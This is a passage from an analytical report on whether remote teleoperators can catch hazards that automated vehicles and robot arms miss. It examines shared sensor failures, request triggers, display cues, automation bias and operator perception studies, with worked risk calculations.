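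### Can teleoperation solve detection failures?

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) classifies the causes of disengagements, events in which the automated system switches off, as solvable by teleoperation or not. The causes come from analyses of California's records. Object detection was the largest cause in the 2021 reports, with 708 of 2,629 disengagements, and the paper classifies all of it as solvable. Its examples are difficult weather and false detections caused by lighting.

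Of the two examples, teleoperation handles the phantom obstacle well. If a patch of light on wet asphalt has produced one, the car is standing still, the video is clear, and the operator can see that the road is empty. Difficult weather varies much more. Rain that has only lowered the detector's confidence may leave a picture that a person can read. In fog thick enough to turn the video gray, the sensible instruction is to wait. That is safe, but it does not "solve" the disengagement as Brecht and colleagues use the word, because they mean that the vehicle continues its trip.

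Their definition also covers only whether a remote operator could in principle get a vehicle moving again after its automation disengages, so it leaves out hazards that the automation overlooked. California's records include a disengagement because the software or a test driver noticed a problem, and the test driver was looking through a windshield, not at a compressed copy of the camera feed. The records therefore overrepresent failures that somebody could see.

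Brecht and colleagues also point out that an operator needs raw sensor data alongside the robot's model of its surroundings to correct that model. If the operator has that data, the claim holds for false alarms and for many clear images that the robot misreads, but not for hazards that the sensors failed to record. Bad weather causes both kinds of failure.

### Camera-only robots and robots with more sensors

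How often bad light or weather impairs both the robot's perception and the operator's view depends on the sensors available to each. According to Possenti and colleagues, cameras give the most detail but are highly sensitive to lighting and weather. Lidar measures shape and distance accurately, but fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces weaken it. Radar works in almost any light and performs well in bad weather, but reflections can create ghost objects. If a robot has only cameras and glare washes out the image, it has no other view of the road to send the operator.

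On March 18, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis of this kind of failure in about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that the agency will examine. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the collision. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the system's detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

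An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The most recent official document, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), dates from July 2. In it, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us." Tesla had until August 12 to respond. News coverage up to early December 2026 reported neither a recall nor a closure.

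The drivers in these crashes had a windshield and their own eyes, so the cases do not measure how often a camera fault misleads a remote operator. NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know the system's view had deteriorated. A remote operator of a car in the same glare would have had the same lack of warning and only the camera's picture to rely on. However, NHTSA records Tesla's statement that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means that the software works from raw light readings, the car might detect a vehicle that is invisible in an operator's ordinary video.

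Robots with several sensors can have the same mismatch on a larger scale. At night, lidar may detect a pedestrian who barely shows up on camera, so an operator with only video is poorly placed to overrule the robot. If the operator also sees the lidar points, the two have fewer blind spots in common even though they share more equipment, and the operator may notice a cluster of points that the software filtered out as noise. Microphones can also help, because a siren or a shout can be heard from behind a van that blocks every camera.

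Possenti and colleagues note that fusion software, which merges data from several sensors, can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A robot with a muddy camera might therefore keep driving competently by lidar and give no warning, while the operator receives the muddy picture.

### Hands, glass and touch

A humanoid or robot arm often blocks its cameras' view with its own body. As a hand closes around a cup, it hides the cup from a camera in the head just as contact begins. An operator who works through that camera loses sight of the cup at the same moment, along with anything next to it, such as a child's finger. A wrist camera helps if it works and the operator can see its image.

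In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, depend on each camera. These models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the researchers blacked out or froze either a camera overlooking the scene or one on the robot's wrist. Both models had high success rates when the cameras worked. With the scene camera dark from the start, π0.5 completed 29% of its tasks and GR00T 52%. With the wrist camera dark, they completed 13% and 12%. Frozen images lowered success further, to 6–9% for the scene camera and below 4% for the wrist camera.

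The frozen images also affected the models gradually. During the first second of a wrist-camera freeze, the models' commands were almost identical to those from a working camera. About 2.5 to 4 seconds into the freeze, the direction of movement was essentially unrelated to the correct one. Someone watching the same frozen feed would see neither the drift nor its consequences. In one set of tasks, the arm controlled by π0.5 displaced other objects in 43% of episodes when the wrist camera was frozen, compared with 5% when it was dark.

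Results were similar on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded ten times with normal images, nine times with the scene camera dark, five times with the scene camera frozen, and never with the wrist camera dark or frozen. Two of the nine successes with the dark scene camera were unsafe because the arm touched something it should not have.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) tested a less drastic, partial degradation in simulation, blurring or fogging the scene camera's image but leaving the wrist camera's image clean. One model succeeded in 54% of episodes on average, and in 60% when software adapted it to the disturbance during the task.

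Transparent objects and poor depth cues cause perception errors even when every camera works. A drinking glass mostly shows whatever is behind it, and a depth sensor that relies on reflected light may measure the table through the glass or return nothing. The software may then treat the space as empty. If the video is sharp, a person can often recognize the glass from its rim and highlights, so this error is largely correctable. It is harder to judge whether the gripper is in front of the glass or behind it, because video from one camera gives few depth cues.

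Thin objects and awkward angles remain difficult for robots too. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with camera positions not used in training. With a method designed to cope with such changes, the robot handled a laptop lid as instructed in all 30 attempts. It placed headphones on a stand in only 14 of 30, up from 5 with ordinary training. The headphone task needs fine alignment, which depends on judging depth correctly.

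Touch supplies information that no camera records, such as whether a plate is slipping or a hand is under a cloth. If the robot has no touch sensors, neither it nor the operator gets this information. If it has them but the operator gets only pictures, the operator is again less informed than the robot. In tests by Suh and colleagues, even sensing its own joint positions helped the robot considerably. When the wrist camera went dark after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of episodes with joint-position sensing and 29% without it. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, the simulator recorded contact forces above 100 newtons, sustained for at least a quarter of a second, in 36% of π0.5's episodes. The frozen picture would not have shown this pressure, so force readings would have been informative too.

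## How do the robot's requests and displays pass its errors to the operator?

Even a hazard that is plainly visible in the camera feed will be missed unless the operator opens the feed and looks at the right part of it. In most robotaxi services, the car's software determines when that happens. The software often also generates the question the operator answers and adds graphics to the video, so an error in its perception can mislead the person who is supposed to correct it.

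### Misses that bring no request

The request trigger is the rule or signal that makes a robot request help from a remote operator. Tesla's operators, like those at Waymo and Zoox, wait for a request. Tesla said in its letter to Markey that they "do not connect to vehicles at will", because internal software assigns every connection. Unless the car is empty, a passenger who notices the chain through the windshield can also request an operator, even if the software has missed it.

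A robot that is confidently wrong may never ask the operator for help, and if it does ask, it also has to wait for the answer. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The robotaxi alerted its operations center, but it had misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over before anyone replied.

A robot that has missed a hazard may still send a request for some other reason. The car facing the chain, for example, might request help with the unusual traffic controls beside it. Suppose that in the worked example the robot sends such a request in 60% of its 1,000 misses, and that these 600 have the same mix of causes as the rest. The operator misses 24% of the 600, or 144, and nobody looks at the other 400. Together, robot and operator now miss 544 hazards instead of 240, and the risk reduction factor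 falls from about 4.2 to about 1.8.

If *r* is the share of the robot's misses that lead to a request and *c* is the operator's miss rate in those cases, the factor is 1 / [1 − *r*(1 − *c*)]. The table gives the factor for different values of *r*.

| Robot's misses that bring a request | Factor, 20% shared causes | Factor, no shared causes | Factor if the operator never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 20 | No limit |
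| 90% | 3.2 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At 60%, a perfect second view would raise the factor only from 1.8 to 2.3, because it can't help with the 400 hazards that nobody looks at. A trigger that fired for every miss would raise the factor to 4.2 with the old cameras.

The factor depends somewhat on the assumed mix of causes. If none of the 200 shared-cause misses triggered a request, the operator would see only hazards that a person can usually catch, and the factor would be 2.3. If all 200 did, it would be 1.6. Either is possible, since mud on a lens may trigger a request for help or may remove the hazard from the software's input without triggering one.

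### Can a robot tell that it is failing?

Much of the recent work on this question concerns robot arms. Researchers run a policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) many times and check whether a monitor raises an alarm on the runs that fail. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs the monitor flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Random guessing gives 50%.

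*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how widely the policy's proposed movements scatter when sampled repeatedly. It raises an alarm only if both measures are high. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78% over five tasks, ranging from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. When it caught a failure, it did so on average 30% of the way through the run.

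*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared two separately tuned copies of the same policy and treated disagreement between them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. This monitor detected failures with an average balanced accuracy of 72% over two simulated benchmarks and a real arm. It raised false alarms on 19% of successful runs and, if both averages cover the same runs, caught about 63% of the failures. On the real arm, using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but added a quarter of a second to each decision.

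If 1 run in 20 fails and the false-alarm rate is 19%, 1,000 runs produce about 30 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so most requests to the operator would be unnecessary. An operator who approved every request would be right about 85% of the time and would get little practice at spotting real failures.

Several of these monitors come with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from the monitor's scores on earlier successful runs, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges that this does not limit missed failures. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also requires the earlier and new runs to come from the same distribution, a condition that new lighting or a cluttered table breaks.

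*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors under such changes and scored them by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. On a real arm running the policy π0, an existing monitor scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54, but so many runs failed that flagging every run would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

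All of these monitors are designed to detect task failure. In *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, annotators marked the frame in which the robot first went off course, by missing the target object or getting stuck. An arm that puts a cup away but bumps a child's hand on the way could count as a success. The 63% from Römer and colleagues is therefore not an estimate of the 60% in the worked example.

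The monitors also use the policy's own camera images. A washed-out image may be unfamiliar enough to raise an alarm, but a frozen image of an ordinary table probably would not be. If a hand is missing from the images, two copies of a policy are also unlikely to disagree about it.

### Would constant watching help?

An operator who watches all the time doesn't need a request from the robot, but having one operator per car would take Waymo about 43 times as many operators as it had on duty in February 2026.

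A less obvious problem is that the operator's attention can decline during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Street video is more interesting than a dial, but the hazards that a mature robot overlooks should be much rarer than Mackworth's double steps, which occurred a dozen times every half hour, and rare events are harder to watch for. According to Koopman, a remote safety driver also reacts more slowly when the computer makes a mistake after a long uneventful stretch.

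Imperfect watching can still be better than a poor trigger. In the worked example, the factor is about 2.3 if a tired observer catches three quarters of what an alert one would, but 1.8 if only 60% of misses trigger a request. Serve turns the video on at intersections, which seems a sensible compromise because each period of watching is short and its start doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. But this leaves the rest of the sidewalk uncovered, and the operator still watches through the robot's cameras.

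### How the question steers the answer

The form of a request affects where the operator looks. A yes/no question such as "Can I pass this van?" directs attention to the van, so the operator can answer it correctly and still send the car into a chain ten meters farther on. Yes/no questions appeal to companies because they are quick to answer and easy to audit. A Waymo car in Austin sent one about a school bus.

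A proposed path narrows the operator's task further. Motional's and May Mobility's operators can approve plans the vehicle has drawn up, and a plan based on a faulty map looks as tidy as any other. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a design in which the car determines which of its normal operating limits it would have to relax and offers paths on that basis. The operator chooses one and oversees only the relaxed limits. If the limit is a rule against crossing a solid line, the operator judges whether crossing is acceptable here. The car remains responsible for determining whether the lane beyond is empty, so if it gets this wrong, the operator has not been asked to check.

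Detection boxes drawn over the video draw the operator's attention to objects the robot has found. This makes a pedestrian without a box harder to notice among parked cars that have them. Boxes can also appear late and in the wrong place. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) warns that perception errors may keep operators from noticing small or partly hidden hazards, and that inconsistent timing makes the situation harder for them to understand. One design it tests cut the median error in displayed distance by up to about 65% compared with another, so where the data is processed affects how far away a pedestrian appears to be.

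The software may also choose which camera view the operator sees. If a request about the road ahead opens only the front view, a cyclist beside the rear wheel is off the screen. The side camera still works, and an operator who thought to open its view would see the cyclist.

Time pressure probably strengthens all these effects. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures operators by correctness and handling time, and Motional counts the time needed to connect and resolve a request. These measures are ordinary for a call center, but approving the car's plan is faster than searching the scene for something it left out. Koopman imagines an operator at night deciding that a vague shape in a crosswalk is only a shadow while the timer runs down.

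### What people do with wrong cues

The best evidence on missing boxes comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The reader and the software examine the same image, much as an operator and a robot do. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi used this case to study human-machine diversity.

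In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 cases with CAD output and another 19 judge the same cases without it. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software was wrong on half of those. When the software had placed no mark at all on a cancer, readers with CAD recalled the patient 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

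The conditional miss rate was 54% for readers working alone and 79% for readers who could see that the software had found nothing. The reader's risk reduction factor fell from about 1.9 to 1.3, although the images were the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups were different people and the test set contained far more software errors than a clinic would see.

A later analysis suggests that skill does not necessarily protect people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined a trial with 50 readers. CAD raised the 44 less discriminating readers' detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most discriminating readers' detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points. Six is a small sample, but a company would want its most discriminating people to review its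 hardest requests.

Experience helped in a newer experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at all experience levels rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% correctly and very experienced ones 45%.

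The direction of these results probably carries over to remote operation, but the numbers don't. Radiologists search still images for a known disease, while an operator has seconds or minutes with moving video in which the hazard could be anything. The mammography studies also cover only abnormalities present in the image, so they provide no evidence about hazards the camera can't see, such as a child behind a van. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, is the closest study of the operator's own task. It had 18 people resolve six recorded traffic situations and measured workload, preference and time, but it did not measure whether their answers were right or give them wrong cues.

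### Displays that redraw the scene

Some operators see a computed scene in place of camera video. In a reconstructed display, software combines depth measurements into a 3D model that the operator can view from any angle. A predicted display shows where things should be by now, to compensate for the transmission delay. Both displays are useful, but they add software between the operator and the street.

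Schwarz and Behnke's *Low-Latency Immersive 6D Televisualization with Spherical Rendering* explains the weaknesses of reconstruction. The view responds at once when the operator's head moves, but changes in the scene usually appear late, if the model can represent moving things at all. Transparent and reflective surfaces give unreliable depth, so parts of the scene can be missing or misplaced. A person who has just approached the robot may not be in the model yet, and one who has left may still appear in it. Displays that draw live depth readings as a point cloud keep up better, but the points are so sparse that operators can often see through objects.

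Schwarz and Behnke instead show the operator live video from two wide-angle cameras on a movable robot head. Until the head catches up with the operator's movement, their software redraws the image as if everything were one meter away. This briefly puts objects nearer or farther than that in slightly wrong positions, but it doesn't delete them. Seven colleagues used the system to fit a peg into a tight hole. With full head movement, all seven succeeded, taking 71 seconds on average. With a fixed view, six succeeded, taking 158 seconds on average.

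Predictive displays fail differently. Majstorović and colleagues describe one that forecasts the positions of both the remote vehicle and the moving objects around it. The display can only forecast positions for objects that the software has detected, so a missed cyclist gets no predicted position. Forecasts for detected objects can also be wrong. The display may show a pedestrian in the road who has stopped at the curb, which is fairly harmless if the operator waits. It is more dangerous if the display shows the lane clearing when the pedestrian has turned back into it.

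### Correcting the robot's model of the scene

Perception modification, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), uses a display designed to let the operator disagree with the robot. In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, Feiler and Diermeyer explain that a detector that reports only high-confidence detections will miss objects. Because a missed object can cause a crash, designers set the threshold low and accept phantom obstacles, which then leave cars stranded. They also doubt that drawing a new path for a stranded car helps much, because planning software normally searches all the free space. If a drivable path exists and the planner has not found it, the problem is probably in perception.

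Their module therefore sits between perception and planning, where it tags every detection inside the operator's polygon as "ignored." In planning mode, the operator sees what the car would do. The car moves only after the operator switches to driving mode, and then at a restricted speed. The operator remains responsible for the marked area and must withdraw it if it stops being drivable.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the concept on five simulated cases, including a phantom one meter in front of a real object, and report that operators resolved the false alarms and recognized the justified stop. Participants in Nick and colleagues' study found a simple version less demanding than drawing paths or setting waypoints, though it still took them 28 seconds on average. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites eight industry experts who recommended the concept as one part of a full teleoperation system.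 Kerbl and Diermeyer extended the concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (2026).

A shared fault can defeat the concept because the same condition can create a false obstacle and hide a real hazard. Low sun on wet asphalt, for example, may produce a false obstacle while washing out a cyclist in the same patch of road. The operator sees glare on a lane that looks empty, judges the obstacle to be a typical false alarm and clears it. Feiler and Diermeyer make the operator responsible for noticing occlusions and blind spots that make the method unsuitable, but an operator cannot always tell that something is hidden.

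The concept can also cause failures when the robot correctly detects a hazard. If lidar has found the cyclist but the operator has only the washed-out video, the operator can see no hazard in the marked area and clear it, which turns a correct detection into a joint miss. Even a low rate of wrong clearances matters because correct detections are so numerous. In the worked example, the robot detects 999,000 hazards. If operators wrongly cleared 1 in 1,000 of them, that would add 999 failures to the 240 hazards that already get past both. The total of 1,239 exceeds the 1,000 misses of the robot alone, for a risk reduction factor of about 0.8.

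Many newer robots cannot use such a correction, because perception modification needs a separate object list or map, and networks that turn images directly into movements generally do not provide one.

### Learning from the operator

Operators can also influence what the robot perceives in the future. Motional told Markey in a letter that plans reviewed by its operators, combined with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data." Robot arms often depend even more directly on people for training. In the tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues, the public version of π0 never succeeded on their arm until they tuned it on 20 demonstrations by a teleoperator.

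These sources show that operators' choices can enter training. They do not show that training makes robots and operators miss the same hazards, though it plausibly could. If an operator approves a path across a chain they cannot see and no harm follows, perhaps because the car stops for another reason, the next model may learn from the record that such lanes are clear. A teleoperator who cannot see a glass behind the robot's hand cannot demonstrate how to avoid it. The method that Römer and colleagues use to choose new demonstrations favors tasks on which the policy is uncertain. It achieved an average success rate of 47% on three real tasks, compared with 39% for the next-best method, but it would tend to pass over tasks on which the policy is confident but wrong.

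Dependence could rise even if every operator's answer were correct, because training on good corrections removes only the errors that people can see. Suppose that, in the worked example, training eliminates 600 of the 800 robot misses that have no shared cause. The robot then misses 400 hazards instead of 1,000, and half of those misses have a shared cause. If the robot sends a request for every miss, robot and operator together miss 210 hazards, down from 240, so the fleet is somewhat safer. But the operator's risk reduction factor has dropped from 4.2 to 1.9, so a company that still used the old figure would credit the operator with more than twice the actual protection.

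## How well do people judge a scene through a robot's sensors?

In the worked example, an operator with a good view misses 1 in 20 hazards. That number is invented. Experiments on remote viewing are the obvious source of a real one, but most measure something slightly different, such as driving time, workload or collisions with cones, and most use people who have never worked as remote operators.

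### A bird's-eye view from the vehicle's own sensors

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people, mostly university students, drive a real car-sized electric vehicle by remote control. Each drove three laps of a 40-by-10-meter parking-lot course while watching a 24-inch screen. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave through a chicane and stop at a line. One display showed video from three cameras facing forward and to the sides. Another showed only lidar points, drawn as if from 7 meters above the vehicle. The combined display paired the front camera with a lidar view from 11 meters overhead.

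| Display | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line | Usability (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cameras | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm | 64.7 | 42.7 |
| Lidar only | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm | 51.1 | 48.0 |
| Front camera and lidar | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm | 77.9 | 34.6 |

People rated the combined display as significantly more usable than either alternative. Its advantages in workload and lap time were significant only against lidar alone. Collisions did not differ significantly, and the average was slightly higher with the combined display than with plain video. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the combination "maximizes safety margins." Drivers stopped closer to the line when they had lidar, as one would expect if flat video conveys distance poorly, but the paper reports no significance test for that difference.

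The combined display gave the operator information that video alone did not, because lidar measures distance directly. But it added nothing to what the vehicle had already sensed. Every point came from a lidar mounted 1.4 meters above the ground, so drawing the points as if seen from 11 meters up does not reveal what is behind a parked van.

The combined display also left out some information. To reduce clutter, the researchers removed ground-level points with a filter from Autoware, an open-source driving software package. If such a filter misclassifies a low object, such as a sagging chain, as road surface, the object disappears from the overhead view. A robot that uses the same filter may miss it too. The display also omitted the side cameras, so anything beside the vehicle appeared only as points.

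Even with good light, stationary obstacles and a fast video link, people hit something about one and a half times per lap. The experiment tested how well they could steer around obstacles they knew about. Kuczma and colleagues cite an earlier online study by Boker and Lanir in which 150 people only watched scenes. In that study, a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. The two results are compatible, since a display can help people steer and still make it harder to notice something unexpected.

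### Ordinary errors and dependence

A poor display and dependence have very different effects on the numbers. A poor display worsens the operator's judgment in every scene, whether or not the robot has seen the hazard, while dependence worsens it specifically in the scenes the robot gets wrong.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a bad video link doubles the operator's miss rate from 5% to 10% in cases without a shared cause. With a shared-cause share of 20%, the conditional miss rate rises from 24% to 28%, and the risk reduction factor falls from 4.2 to 3.6. Any reasonable test would reveal the problem, because the operator's overall miss rate also doubles.

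If the link stays good but the shared-cause share rises from 20% to 30%, the factor falls further, to 3.0, while the operator's overall miss rate rises only from 5.02% to 5.03%. Researchers who compare averages can easily find the bad link but have almost no chance of finding the change in dependence.

### Field of view

A forward camera can miss people who approach from behind or from the side. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulation. Thirty-seven licensed drivers acted as remote assistants for a shuttle that had stopped at a busy intersection because of a signal failure. They pressed a button when they saw a gap in traffic long enough for a left turn. From the driver's perspective, pedestrians coming from behind appeared on screen only when they were almost 8 meters ahead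 of the vehicle's reference point. Two elevated views showed them before they reached that point. But the choice of view had no significant overall effect on collisions.

A wider view can also make a scene harder to understand. In Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), people watching videos of driving understood the scene less well with an additional rear-view feed than without it. The extra picture may have drawn attention away from the road ahead. In another experiment, people watching 360-degree video reacted faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. Only the format differed, so this gain came from making the footage easier to explore. Both experiments used recorded scenes that the viewers could not influence.

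A narrow view limits only the operator if the robot has working side cameras but the operator sees only the front. If neither has a camera view of the side, the narrow view is a shared cause of errors by both. An experiment that tests only people cannot distinguish these cases.

### Fog and correct boxes

Schrank and colleagues also added fog that cut visibility to 25 meters. With video alone, the collision rate in fog was 0.41. When the display drew three-dimensional boxes around the relevant road users, to represent data from the vehicle's other sensors, the rate fell to 0.11, the same as the average in clear weather. People did not take significantly longer to decide in fog, although their decisions were worse. With the boxes, they took 28 seconds on average instead of 23, which may mean they were more careful. Some participants may also have taken risks they would avoid with a real shuttle.

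The benefit of a high viewpoint is harder to interpret. The paper's "third-person view" had the worst rate in fog without boxes, 0.65. The text describes this view as from above and behind, but the list of camera positions places the camera 30 meters up, pointing straight down. If the list is right, the ground would be beyond the limit of visibility, so the result is unsurprising.

The experiment had no reported condition with wrong or missing boxes, so it shows only how much correct detections help. Suppose the robot fails to produce boxes in 1 out of 100 foggy scenes, and people then do as badly as they did without boxes in the experiment. The average collision rate would rise only from 0.110 to 0.113, but the rate in the scenes without boxes would be 0.41. It could be even higher, since people may take a missing box as evidence that nothing is there.

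Boxes therefore reduce ordinary errors while increasing dependence. Without them, the operator would do badly in fog whether or not the robot had detected the traffic, and so would be more independent of the robot but less safe. A developer should generally prefer the boxes, but should not use the 0.11 to estimate how well the operator catches the robot's misses.

The same caution applies to displays that color objects by type. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* (2025) reports two user studies of hazard perception and situation awareness (understanding what is happening and what may happen next). Coloring only selected types of object often worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better. In real use, if the software misclassified an object, the display would give it the wrong color or none.

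### Video quality and delay

Compression and transmission delay affect only the operator's copy of the scene, so the errors they cause are mostly independent of the robot's. Compression may still add some dependence, because it probably does the most damage to small, faint objects that are also hard for detectors to pick out.

In *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) lowered the quality of driving video and measured how quickly people reacted to moving obstacles. The two heaviest levels of compression significantly slowed reactions. People noticed the deterioration at a milder level, before it significantly slowed them. That is fairly reassuring when the whole picture gets worse, but a localized smear may be harder to notice.

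Automatic quality checks can miss such smears. In *Beyond VMAF* (Trautmannsheimer, Grauberger and Diermeyer, 2026), 264 people rated eight-second driving clips online at four levels of compression. Retraining VMAF, Netflix's automatic measure of video quality, on these ratings reduced its typical error by 15%. Some clips still received high scores even though compression had visibly damaged areas that mattered for driving. A system that approves the operator's feed by its overall score could therefore approve one in which a pedestrian is unrecognizable. The ratings were opinions of the video, so they do not show how many hazards the viewers would have missed.

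Delay is mainly a problem for remote driving. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive a simulated car past pedestrians, rolling obstacles and construction sites. The setup already took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering movement. They added another 100 or 300 milliseconds and sent the video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second, with an undelayed, high-quality feed for comparison.

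The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer added delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the longer delay could have reduced crashes modestly or increased them more than sevenfold. Video quality had no reliable effect on crashes. Drivers reported more mental demand and effort in the worst condition than in the best. The paper puts more weight on changes in heart rate, but its table shows heart rate and the time between beats both rising, which is hard to reconcile.

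According to the same paper, Neumeier and colleagues found in 2019 that 150 milliseconds of added delay did not significantly impair driving. An added delay of 300 milliseconds did impair it, especially on a course around pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow maneuvers. A remote assistant who approves a stopped car's plan can tolerate more delay, but only up to a point. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, an oncoming car traveling at 40 kilometers per hour is 2.8 meters closer than it looks.

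Some errors that seem to be caused by the display come from the operator's inexperience. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyzed 183 interventions by safety drivers while other people drove remotely in Las Vegas. Safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 kilometers of experience. Laboratory studies of beginners may therefore overstate the error rate of trained operators. The study covers only interventions attributed to the remote driver's performance, so it does not show how often trained operators overlook hazards that software has also missed.

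### Understanding a scene after a sudden request

A remote operator often joins a scene already under way. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a document published by the UK government, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds after a car prompts the person inside to take over. These times are probably optimistic for remote work. The person inside may have been looking at a phone, but has been in the car all along and can see through the windows, while a remote operator first has to work out where the vehicle is and which way each camera faces. People can also respond before they understand the scene, for example by pressing a button before noticing a cyclist.

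In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied understanding without telling people what to look for. They stopped eight driving videos and asked ten people to describe what was happening and what could happen next. This is closer to the operator's task than asking about a particular pedestrian. They used the answers to classify the kinds of things people mention, and did not try to establish how long an operator needs to understand a scene.

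*Far Out* (Graf, 2024) describes display software that helps the operator quickly recognize what may have caused a request. This should shorten the operator's search when the robot has identified the cause correctly, but a mistaken identification could direct the operator to the wrong part of the scene.

Sound and touch might help people who cannot watch every camera at once. There is little evidence for sound. Mutzenich's rear-view experiment also compared videos with and without audio, but the thesis's abstract reports an effect only for the rear-view feed. The evidence for touch is stronger. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored self-driving ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Touch cues, alone or with visual ones, significantly improved situation awareness over visual cues alone without increasing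 workload.

That study, like the one by Schrank and colleagues, asked people to rate their own awareness. Self-ratings are a particularly weak measure for shared-cause failures, because an operator who has no sign of a child behind a van may sincerely report understanding the scene very well.

### Robot arms and disaster sites

Operating a robot arm requires finer judgments of depth than most driving, and operators must also translate what they see into hand movements. Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, had 27 people use an arm with a hot wire to cut a shape from a block of styrofoam. One group compared controls that always used the same directions with controls that matched the selected camera view. Matching the controls to the view significantly improved the cuts. All versions of the interface had the same three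 cameras and a virtual model of the robot, so the improvement came from making the views easier to act on. The study does not show what another camera would add.

*The Vicarios Virtual Reality Interface for Remote Robotic Teleoperation* (Naceri, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2021) compared a virtual scene with stereo video for picking up and placing objects with a robot arm. People performed as well or better in the virtual scene, and significantly better when they could jump between viewpoints. But the software drew the robot and its workbench from models prepared in advance and used live depth data for the ball and its stand. This approach suits a known workbench better than a kitchen, where a child may put a hand into the work area.

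Burke, Murphy, Coovert and Riddle (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, observed operators of search-and-rescue ground robots during a 16-hour disaster drill. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. They had difficulty fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and compensated by talking to teammates who were there.

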